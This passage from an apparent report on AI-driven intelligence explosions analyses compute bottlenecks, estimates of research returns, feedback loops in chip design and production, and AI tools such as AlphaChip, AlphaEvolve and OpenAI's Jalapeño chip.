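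Suppose that in the earlier two-year example (λ = 0.5, β = 0.4), the ceiling starts level with the AI workforce. Each time software doubles, the workforce doubles too, but the ceiling rises by only 87%. The explosion then takes four years instead of two. If the ceiling rose by less than 74% per doubling, growth would slow down instead of accelerating.

With a ceiling of this kind, early effort matters more than late effort, which was not true in the simple model. In the four-year case, the ceiling has risen only 512-fold by the time software reaches 1,024 times its starting level. From then on, at least half the AI workforce is surplus to research and could serve customers without slowing the explosion. Diverting half the workforce before that point slows the explosion by about three months in total. Using the surplus to research ways of raising the ceiling might not help, because Trammell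 expects that research to face the same limits.

The ceiling applies to the number of researchers, but AI could also improve their research taste, which is their skill at choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts, estimates that the value of research taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability. The AI Futures Project had assumed about 8 points in its forecasting model. Using 4.6 instead raises the share of simulations in which better taste alone produces an explosion from 51% to 88%. The test measures only some components of taste, so the new share depends on an assumption about the rest. If that assumption is roughly right, an AI that had reached the ceiling on useful labour could still speed up its research by choosing better experiments.

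## Why research effort also needs compute for experiments

An AI that chooses its experiments well still needs chips to run them. In machine learning, running experiments means training models, changing one thing at a time and measuring the results. Doubling the number of AI copies working on research does not double the chips they can use to test their ideas. If testing limits the pace of research, moving more AI labour into self-improvement may do little to speed it up.

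### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists have a standard formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), for how workers and machines combine to produce goods. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, applied it to AI research. Let L be the AI labour in research and K the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. Then:

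> pace of software progress = [α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α reflects how much experiments matter relative to labour, and Davidson sets it at one half. ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1, the inputs are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α·L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Adding labour then always speeds up research, though by less than increasing both inputs would. When ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K still at 1 the pace of research can never exceed α^(1/ρ).

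The table gives the pace, compared with the start, when only AI labour grows.

| AI labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

With ρ = −1, ten times the labour gives nearly all the speed-up that unlimited labour could. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. When Epoch AI raised the objection that Davidson set out to answer, it cited a figure for American factories that corresponds to −0.4. If AI research worked like those factories, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make software progress less than six times as fast as now, and progress would then slow down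 as ideas got harder to find.

A bottleneck of this kind changes how much research slows when AI labour is diverted to other work. At ρ = 0, diverting half the AI labour slows research by 29% at any stage. At ρ = −0.2, it slows research by 30% at the start but only 14% once labour has grown a thousandfold. Losing half the experimental chips at that later stage would slow research by 43%. So labour matters more early than late, unlike in the simple model, because it later becomes plentiful relative to chips.

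### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that the factory figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. Their median guess was six times faster, though the sample is small.

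If a factory doubles its workers without adding machines, they get in each other's way at first, but managers later rearrange the work to make better use of them. Consistent with this, estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. Human industries need years to adjust, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks. They might also switch to kinds of research that need few experiments, such as better scaffolding. The CES formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input, but a company with several routes to better AI needs only one that isn't blocked.

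He also finds the implied ceilings too low to believe. With abundant labour, a company could stop unpromising experiments early, design better ones, run them at smaller scale and tune every part of its software. Based on his own thinking and conversations with AI researchers, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He is judging a situation nobody has seen, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

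Davidson's most consequential reply is that the second input should be experiments rather than chips, since researchers need chips only to run experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, so the formula's output doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the bottleneck disappears.

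A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better software doesn't give a company more of these because the largest models improve too. Davidson responds that progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly depend on near-frontier experiments. It doesn't rule out a mild dependence as convincingly, because the number of researchers also grew and could have made up for part of the loss.

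In the comments on Davidson's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the formula itself. He argued that computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human research labour by three or four at most. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should by now be so scarce that more chips hardly help, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share is growing. Davidson accepted this as an argument against the simple version of the formula. He thought it had less force if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less.

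Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would surely make much slower progress, perhaps a tenth as fast. It would be an odd coincidence if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson called this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version too, though not a decisive one. He pointed out that researchers today ask for more chips, while the slow-thinking staff would not, because they could not use all the chips they already had.

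His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and he gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective compute for training rises by a factor of 100,000 within a year on existing hardware. He expects compute to matter little early in an explosion, since values of ρ in his range give similar results until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. In the table, however, the pace is already three times higher at ρ = 0 than at ρ = −0.2 after a thousandfold increase in labour.

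### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using 27 company-years of data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy far more computing power per researcher, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change its ratio. The size of this response gives the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). There is a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

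They estimated σ in two ways. The first uses labour and computing power as the inputs to research and gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. The second replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute that the company used to train its models. This gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the margin of error includes zero. If σ is zero, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

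The same purchases support both answers because the price falls in one version and rises in the other. Each calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that an experiment of a given size relative to the frontier became more expensive. Over the same period, companies shifted their research spending from staff to compute. They were replacing people with a cheaper input if the relevant price is that of a calculation, but paying more for something they couldn't do without if it is that of an experiment.

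The first version has better data, but if it described research correctly, its estimate should not have changed after allowing for the size of training runs. Instead, the estimate collapsed. This weakly favours the second version. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They based this on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, but Davidson believes it fell. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

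Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also describe the evidence on compute as mixed. From the limited data available, they conclude that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. The transformer's history supports both answers, because small tests understated its advantage but still revealed the trend.

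### What a fixed supply of chips does to the returns

The value of ρ also determines how high the returns to research, r, must be for an explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, r above 1 is enough if ρ is above 0. If ρ is 0, r multiplied by labour's exponent in the formula must exceed 1. If ρ is below 0, no value of r is enough as long as ideas get harder to find. In that case, progress may speed up a great deal on the way to the ceiling, but it cannot keep accelerating.

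Ho and Whitfill worked through the middle case. They put the exponent on compute at about two thirds, because they guess that compute takes 59–75% of AI companies' research spending, and a company that spends well divides its budget between inputs in proportion to their exponents. Labour's exponent is then one third, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%. The smaller exponent also cuts their estimate of r for training language models to a third, from 1.89 to 0.63. Even the top of the range falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

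They also made a second estimate from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training became about three times as efficient. This implies an r of about 0.96 before correcting for the fixed supply of chips and 0.32 after. Davidson and Houlden corrected for the same constraint but lowered their r only from 4 to 3. Much of the disagreement about a software explosion is over which correction is more accurate.

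The threefold cut in r assumes that better software yields no additional useful experiments. If each doubling of software efficiency also allowed just 23% more experiments of equal value, an r of 1.89 before the cut would fall only to the threshold. If it allowed twice as many, there would be no cut.

Cunningham and colleagues count spending on experiments as part of research effort. They roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the present gain at about 9% and rising. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill say they do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and so cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

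Better evidence would have to come from experiments on research itself. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers computing budgets at random and comparing how much each group discovers. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better data. Testing a method at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues propose cheaper alternatives. A company could vary how much AI labour its teams receive instead of how many people they have. Or it could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

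### Dividing the chips inside research

AI researchers and the experiments they design both run on chips, so a company that has set aside some of its chips for self-improvement must still divide them between the two. Tadepalli leaves this division to future research, and most models of an intelligence explosion fix it in advance.

Suppose the pace of research is proportional to (chips running researchers)^(1/3) × (chips running experiments)^(2/3), with exponents that match Ho and Whitfill's. The best split is then one chip for researchers to every two for experiments, the same ratio as the exponents.

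| Share of research chips running AI researchers | Pace, compared with the best split |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 95% |
| 33% | 100% |
| 50% | about 95% |
| 80% | 60% |

Moderate mistakes in dividing research chips between AI researchers and experiments slow progress slightly, and an even split reduces the pace by only about 5%. But a company that put 80% of its research chips into running AI researchers would lose 40% of its pace, even though it had devoted as much computing power to improving AI.

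The best split also changes as software improves, unless ρ is exactly 0. In the earlier formula with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, half the chips should run researchers at the start. If better software then lets each chip run a thousand times as many researchers, but doesn't increase the number of useful experiments each chip can run, the best share falls to 24%. The company then has several hundred times as many AI researchers as before, running on fewer than half as many chips. The share of chips running AI researchers is therefore a misleading measure of the company's commitment to self-improvement, because it can fall while the number of researchers grows.

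In practice, companies seem to be moving in the other direction, from a low starting point. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth is consistent with AI systems only now becoming good enough to be worth running as researchers. It is weak evidence about the best split of compute after they have taken over the research.

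A company has less freedom to divert effort from research than the earlier figures for labour suggest, because chips can move between running AI workers and running experiments. With a thousandfold increase in labour and ρ = −0.2, halving the AI labour alone slowed research by only 14%. Sending half the AI workers to serve customers also takes away chips that the company could have used for experiments. In the CES formula, halving both inputs halves the output, whatever the value of ρ. The share of effort, θ, therefore matters as much as it did in the simple model, provided that it counts all the chips in research and the company divides them well. Under those conditions, diverting effort again matters equally in early and late months. The exception is chips that suit customer service but not experiments, which the company can divert late in the process with much less effect on research.

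### Getting more from each experiment

If chips limit the number of experiments, a company can still try to learn more from each one. The *AI Futures Model*, a forecasting model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, builds on this idea. It calculates experiment throughput, the rate at which a company can run experiments, from the company's coding labour and compute, using the CES formula with a median ρ of about −0.15. It then multiplies throughput by research taste, so a company can double its research effort by running twice as many experiments or by choosing ones that are twice as informative.

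In the model, AI first takes over all the coding. This speeds up experiments, but compute soon becomes the limit, and further coding labour adds less and less. AI then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and people no longer contribute to the research. After that, progress depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves.

Taste can produce an explosion by itself if it improves fast enough as software advances. Suppose that throughput stays constant and taste grows in proportion to S^m, where S is the level of software. Because ideas get harder to find at the rate β, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β). If m is greater than β, each advance in software improves the choice of experiments by more than it raises the difficulty of the next advance, so growth accelerates without extra chips or better coding. The growth equation involves the same comparison,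 but with more researchers instead of better judgement.

At the median settings, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the one before, even as AI's research taste improves. But the settings are very uncertain. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and the later TasteVal results would raise that share. The result depends on how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical researchers do, and on how fast AI's taste will improve. The AI Futures Project estimated the rate of improvement from how fast AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures, which may be a poor guide to research judgement.

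Every copy of a model has the same taste, so assigning half the copies to serve customers does not make the rest any worse at choosing experiments. But if chips are moved to serving customers too, the company can run fewer experiments. A company that relied on taste would therefore do best to protect its experiments and the training of better models, and could worry less about the size of its AI workforce.

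Taste cannot fully replace experiments, because researchers acquire it by seeing how experiments turn out. A commenter on Davidson's essay argued that taste also goes out of date as a field advances, so AI could not just absorb it from old papers. Davidson replied that AI copies can pool what they learn. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human researcher might see ten of them, while an AI could learn from them all. Pooling would let AIs learn more from each experiment, but the supply of new experience would still depend on chips.

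In this model, takeoff can be rapid without a taste-only explosion because the company's stock of chips keeps growing. The model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, puts the chance at 30% in his own forecast, partly because AI could shift research towards questions that need more thought and less compute. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates for fully automated coding earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

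The model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses, and its results may depend on this detail. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) presents a version with eight parameters. It doesn't model research taste as a separate skill, and it sets ρ to 0. It also assumes that AI never takes over all the work. If AI can do a fraction f of the research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the effect of their labour by 1/(1 − f). At 99% automation, this is a factor of 100.

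The exponent on labour in Kwa's model is low, between about 0.1 and 0.35, so that hundredfold gain in labour makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in late 2032, and by 2035 most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as today, because compute also keeps growing, by 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The model therefore doesn't test whether software progress could explode on a fixed stock of chips. Kwa designed it to forecast when automation arrives, and it may understate how fast progress is after that because it doesn't model research taste separately.

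Kwa argues that ρ can be set to 0 because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models. With equal weights, a ρ of −0.15 would lower the pace by about 9% after a tenfold change in that ratio and by about a third after a hundredfold change, so setting ρ to 0 makes little difference in the slower simulations but overstates the pace of the fastest ones. Even with this assumption, which favours labour, he finds that growth in compute adds more to research output than growth in labour does.

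## Work on chips: higher returns, longer delays

If a lack of computing power holds research back more than a lack of labour does, an AI might do better to work on increasing computing power. Besides earning money to buy chips, it could help design better ones or make more of them. Returns to chip research have historically been higher than most estimates of returns to software research. But a company can use a better training method in its next training run, while a better chip has to be manufactured first.

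### From AI labour to more compute

Forethought uses "chip design" broadly, to cover all the research that makes chips better. This includes research at Nvidia, which designs AI chips, at TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan, and at ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. An AI's work on chips brings no benefit until factories have adopted the new technology and produced a stock of chips. The AI's developer can then train better models and run more copies of them, which supplies more AI labour for the next round of design.

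In chip production, robots build and run more factories, which raises the number of chips instead of their quality. The extra chips train and run more AI, the AI designs better robots, and the robots build more factories. AI will probably take over this work last, because it requires many kinds of physical labour along the whole supply chain.

In 2025, Forethought compared these two feedback loops with the software loop. It calls its numbers very rough, and its odds don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

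| | Software | Chip design | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | AI research | Research at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies | Building and running chip factories |
| Main delay | Months, to train a new model | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | Years, to build factories |
| Chance that the loop accelerates alone | about 50% | about 65% | about 80% |
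| Chance that it accelerates together with the loops to its left | – | about 75% | about 90% |
| Room for growth in effective compute | about 12 powers of ten | about 6 | about 5 |

The loops with the longest delays have the best odds. They have less room for growth than software, but chip technology could still improve by six powers of ten, or about 20 doublings. Engineers could achieve about two of the six with the present kind of chip. The other four are possible only if chips approach Landauer's limit, a physical bound on how little energy ordinary computation can use. Chip production is limited by energy. The energy available on Earth would support growth of five powers of ten, and capturing all the sun's output from space would add another nine.

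### Why the returns look higher

The case for chip design rests mainly on its high returns to research, r. According to the figures in Thorstad's argument, each doubling of research effort on chips has produced about five doublings of the technology, which makes r about 5. Estimates of r for software mostly lie between 0.8 and 2.

Forethought adjusts the r of 5 to get a figure for AI. Hardware research needs equipment and physical experiments as well as thought, so Forethought assumes that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, which lowers r to 3. It then doubles r to 6, because better chips also allow a company to train more capable models, and lowers it to 4 because improvements will get harder to find. Because some experts believe present chip technology is nearing its limits, it lowers r again by an unstated amount and concludes that r is still comfortably above 1.

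The doubling is the most doubtful step. Without it, the same reduction for growing difficulty leaves r at 2, which is still enough. For r then to fall to 1, thinking's share of the inputs to hardware research would have to be as little as 30%. That is possible, since much of the work at TSMC and ASML is testing materials and machines, but it is far below Forethought's guess.

For chip production, r can be estimated without historical data. If robots can build everything that a chip factory requires, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, and r is 1. Any improvement in the robots' design raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The years of delay may not be permanent. Fruit flies, including their brains, double in number in days, so it is physically possible for computing hardware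 to reproduce very quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and factories that make general-purpose chips may never reproduce that quickly.

When several loops run together, Forethought adds up their values of r, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. This matters most if the value for software alone is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for software was 0.63 after they adjusted for a fixed supply of chips, so work on chips would need to contribute just over 0.37. That work would also weaken the case for their adjustment, because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer be fixed.

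The loops could still fail together. Both kinds of chip work lose value if extra computing power stops making AI more intelligent, and all three loops weaken if extra intelligence does little to help research.

### Which work to do first

Forethought recommends that anyone who wants AI to progress as fast as possible start with the work that has the shortest delays. That work is fine-tuning and similar improvements to finished models, which take days or weeks, followed by new training runs. As those gains run out, effort should move to chip designs that existing factories can print without refitting, and only later to the factories' own equipment. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until someone builds and installs the new machines. Forethought also recommends work on shortening the delays themselves, for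 example by finding faster ways to build factories.

Whether to wait before starting on chips depends on how fast software is improving. In the earlier two-year example (λ = 0.5, β = 0.4), software research leads to an explosion in 24 months on a fixed stock of chips. If progress starts at today's pace, the explosion takes about nine years under the same equation. Suppose the AI spends a tenth of its effort during the first nine months designing a chip that is twice as fast, and the company replaces all its chips the day the new ones arrive.

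| New chips arrive | Explosion in the fast case | Explosion in the slow case |
|---|---|---|
| No chip project | 24.0 months | 9.1 years |
| Month 15 | 21.7 months | 6.8 years |
| Month 22 | 23.7 months | 7.0 years |
| Month 36 | 24.5 months | 7.3 years |

In the fast case, the benefit of working on chips depends almost entirely on the delay. Chips that arrive in month 15 bring the explosion forward by ten weeks, and chips that arrive in month 22 bring it forward by about a week. If the chips take three years, they arrive too late to help, and the project delays the explosion by two weeks. In the slow case, the project saves about two years even with the longest delay.

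The example's assumptions favor chip work, since a tenth of the effort may not be enough to double chip speed and no company replaces all its hardware in a day. But it shows a weakness in the advice to take the shortest delays first. Someone who followed that advice strictly would do no chip work until software progress ran out, and would then have to wait for the factories. Forethought gives only even odds that software progress will accelerate by itself, so a small early project on chips is good insurance, because it loses two weeks if software turns out to be fast and saves years if it does not.

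In one Forethought scenario, a software explosion slows down after software has improved by about three powers of ten, and the chip loops then start up slowly because nobody has shortened their delays. In another, software improves by six powers of ten or more within months. The resulting AI can cut the delays in chip design and production, so those loops start quickly, before the software gains have visibly faded. An AI that expected the second outcome would have good reason to leave chips until later, since a far more capable successor could do the same work in a fraction of the time.

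In a third scenario, there is no software explosion. AI progress continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace while robots and factories multiply, and eventually becomes extremely fast because the physical limits are so distant. Early effort on factories would matter a great deal in this scenario because software offers no quicker route.

### How much automation is enough

So far, AI has done either all of the work in a loop or none of it. Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which it does some of the work in several sectors at once. For each sector, the automation fraction f is the fraction of tasks that AI can do. Growth becomes explosive when:

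> 1 × f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.53 × f(general research) + 1 × f(production) > 1

General research raises productivity across the economy, and production is the making of goods, including chips. Each multiplier shows how strongly the sector feeds back into the supply of AI labour. The 5 is the historical return to hardware research, the ratio of chip doublings to research doublings used earlier.

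Suppose, for example, that AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research and none elsewhere, while the number of human researchers stays constant. If the amount of AI labour doubles, total research effort on hardware rises by a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%. A full doubling of effort brings five doublings of computing power per dollar, so a fifth of a doubling brings one. The same spending then buys twice the computing power, which runs twice the AI labour, so one doubling of AI labour leads to exactly one more. If AI does more than 20% of the tasks, each doubling leads to more than one, and growth accelerates.

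| Tasks that AI does | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of software research | 1.00 | at the threshold |
| 20% of hardware research | 1.00 | at the threshold |
| 17% of both | 1.02 | just above the threshold |
| 100% of software research, 5% in the other three sectors | 1.33 | infinite growth within six years |
| 15% in all four sectors | 1.13 | infinite growth after about 16 years |
| 20% in all four sectors | 1.51 | infinite growth after about 9 years |

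AI could set off explosive growth by doing only a fifth of the tasks in chip research, whereas it would have to do almost all of software research to have the same effect. Even in the six-year case, where AI does all the software research and only a twentieth of the hardware research, hardware accounts for 0.25 of the 0.33 by which the sum exceeds 1.

A higher sum can come with a later explosion. Automating a fifth of every sector gives a sum of 1.51 and an explosion in nine years, while full automation of software with 5% elsewhere gives 1.33 and an explosion in six. The sum determines whether growth accelerates, but the date also depends on the initial growth rate. Full automation probably gives software a large immediate boost, because all the rapid growth in AI labour then goes into software research.

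The result is sensitive to the weight on software. If that weight were Ho and Whitfill's 0.63 instead of 1, the six-year case would add up to 0.96, and growth would not become explosive. Raising the automation of hardware research from 5% to 6% would offset this by lifting the sum back above 1.

### Automation is not the share of effort

The automation fraction, f, is the share of tasks in a field that AI can do, while the share of effort, θ, is the share of AI labour that its owner chooses to devote to that field. If an AI can do 60% of the tasks in chip research and its owner devotes 2% of its AI labour to them, f is 0.6 and θ is 0.02.

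Davidson and colleagues hold each sector's share of resources constant, so the shares drop out of the condition for an explosion. If a company raises the share of its AI labour in chip research from 2% to 4%, it gets more research done at every stage, but a further doubling of all AI labour still raises research effort by the same proportion as before. The larger share therefore makes any explosion happen sooner but doesn't affect whether one happens, just as θ did in the simple model of software.

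If the share of AI labour assigned to chip research is zero, the hardware term disappears from the sum, even if AI could do 60% of the tasks. Assigning a little AI labour to chip research can therefore turn ordinary growth into explosive growth, and adding more only changes when the explosion happens. In this model, an AI or a company that puts all its effort into software could miss an explosion that a small amount of chip work would have produced.

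The model is also limited by its fixed shares. A company that saw higher returns in hardware would move effort there, and one that couldn't run enough experiments would buy more chips. The model can compare constant divisions of effort, but it can't show what happens when the division changes over time.

The multipliers come from historical data on human research, mostly on chips that were far from their physical limits. If the return to hardware research fell from 5 to 2, AI would need to do half of the tasks, instead of a fifth, for hardware alone to reach the threshold. Such a fall is plausible after chips improve by a few more powers of ten, so the low threshold is more reliable for the start of an explosion than for its later stages.

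The condition also assumes that extra AI labour always adds something even when human labour stays the same, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula. If the remaining human tasks are a bottleneck, automation that stays at 5% or 20% will not sustain acceleration. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still be explosive in this case if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This requirement is much harder to meet for hardware than for software, because AI companies have ready access to data on their own researchers' work, while much chip expertise passes from master to apprentice at other companies.

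The condition also has no term for delay. If new chips always take at least 15 months to arrive, this year's research has to run on last year's designs. Each generation could still bring a larger improvement than the one before, but the hardware loop alone could not reach infinity on a finite date, although it does in the equations. Hardware's high returns would lead to a very fast explosion only if AI also shortened the delays or if software sped up in the meantime.

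### What AI already does for chips

AI has helped design its own hardware since at least 2020, when Google introduced AlphaChip, a system that arranges the components of a chip. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the system treats the task as a kind of game, placing one component at a time on an empty grid and receiving a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It first trains on parts of earlier chips and improves with experience. It produces a layout in hours, while engineers need weeks or months.

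Google uses AlphaChip to lay out parts of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains and runs its AI models. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of circuitry on the TPU v5e, using 3.2% less wire than human experts. On the later Trillium chip, it laid out 25 blocks and used 6.2% less. Shorter wires help a chip run faster on less power, but using a few per cent less wire falls far short of doubling computing power.

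Critics questioned even these gains in an invited paper at a 2023 conference. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the published method, because they had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used a twentieth of the resources for collecting experience, and had stopped training too soon. All three helped to develop AlphaChip, so they are not neutral, and their reply does not settle how much better AlphaChip is than the best rival tools. Google's use of AlphaChip in successive generations of TPUs is better evidence that it is useful.

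AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a wider range. It uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a piece of code, runs automatic tests to score each version, and builds on the versions that score best. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its results across Google's computing systems:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
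| Dividing up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | Made this step 23% faster and cut total training time by 1% |
| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Removed unnecessary bits |

The first two rows are software improvements, which Google could apply to machines it already had. Google could not use the simplified circuit until the next TPU. The circuit was also the least impressive of the three, since the tools that engineers use later in the design process independently found the same simplification.

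All of these gains are small compared with normal chip progress. At the historical pace of one doubling every two years, chips improved by about 0.7% every week. AlphaEvolve's effect on engineering speed may matter more for an intelligence explosion. It cut the engineering time for tuning the matrix multiplications from several months to days.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a year later the system had moved from experiments to regular use in designing the next generation of TPUs, and that it had proposed another circuit, efficient but counterintuitive, which Google built into the silicon. In two days it also found better rules for managing a chip's cache (its small store of quickly accessible data), a task that had previously taken people months. In chip manufacturing, the semiconductor company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the process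 of printing circuits, run several times faster.

AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score the result, which, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, rules out tasks that need manual experiments. Much of the research on materials and factory equipment requires such experiments, so AI may take over circuit design long before it can do much of the research at TSMC or ASML. The reports on AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve measure speed and efficiency, not the fraction of hardware research that AI performs, so they can't show how close the industry is to the 20% threshold.

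### Faster designs, the same factories

In June 2026, OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it designed with the semiconductor company Broadcom. OpenAI's own models helped with the work. The design took about nine months, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* says an advanced chip usually takes two to three years. Broadcom's chief executive said early samples cut the cost of running models by about half compared with a typical AI chip.

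OpenAI credits AI with only part of the speed, and some of the rest must come from Broadcom's experience. Jalapeño is designed for running models, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia for training. The chip would contribute to self-improvement mainly by running more AI researchers, or by handling customers' requests so that other chips are free for experiments.

Jalapeño's timetable also shows how much delay remains after the design is finished. Samples were already running in OpenAI's laboratories when it presented the chip, but TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reported that OpenAI planned to deploy it only by the end of the year. This leaves up to six months between working samples and use, in addition to the time TSMC took to make the samples.

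If everything after the design takes six months, which is optimistic, cutting the design time from 30 months to nine shortens the whole cycle from 36 months to 15. Some developers hope to cut design time much further. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who helped create AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025 to build a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips train better AI. In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie describes what would become possible if a chip took a week to design. The cycle would then last a little over six months, almost all of it manufacturing and installation. Using more AI labour to speed up design would save at most another week, although it could still make the designs better.

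Other projects aim to give AI more of the design process. In September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, announced that they would develop a specialised model to operate Synopsys's tools, but gave no release date. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, engineers would set goals for speed, power and size, and AI agents would run the tools until the design was ready for review.

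The startup Architect Labs has gone further. Its AI agents designed and verified Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with a new architecture, after people chose the workloads it should handle well. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per unit of energy in simulation as a simple conventional processor core, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 workloads that the agents had not used to tune the design. Nobody has manufactured the chip, and it was not compared with an AI chip. But choosing a new architecture is a much larger part of chip research than arranging components or trimming a circuit.

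Manufacturing often exposes errors that simulation missed. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* describes a 2026 survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group in which only 5% of respondents said their chip had worked the first time it was made, down from 14.4% in 2024. The others faced at least one more round of corrections and manufacturing. Harry Foster, who leads the research at Siemens, warned against blaming the decline on any single cause. AI that caught more errors before manufacturing could save months per chip, because each extra round means another wait for the factory.

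For now, new generations of chips arrive more slowly than new models. HotHardware reports that the next version of Jalapeño is due in 2028, with a new one each year after that. An AI company that trains a new model every three months would train about four models between yearly chip releases.

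## Earning money and buying hardware first

An AI can do paid work and use the money to buy chips from existing chipmakers instead of designing its own. Paid work takes time away from research, so self-improvement slows at first and speeds up once the new chips are running.

### Hall's accountant

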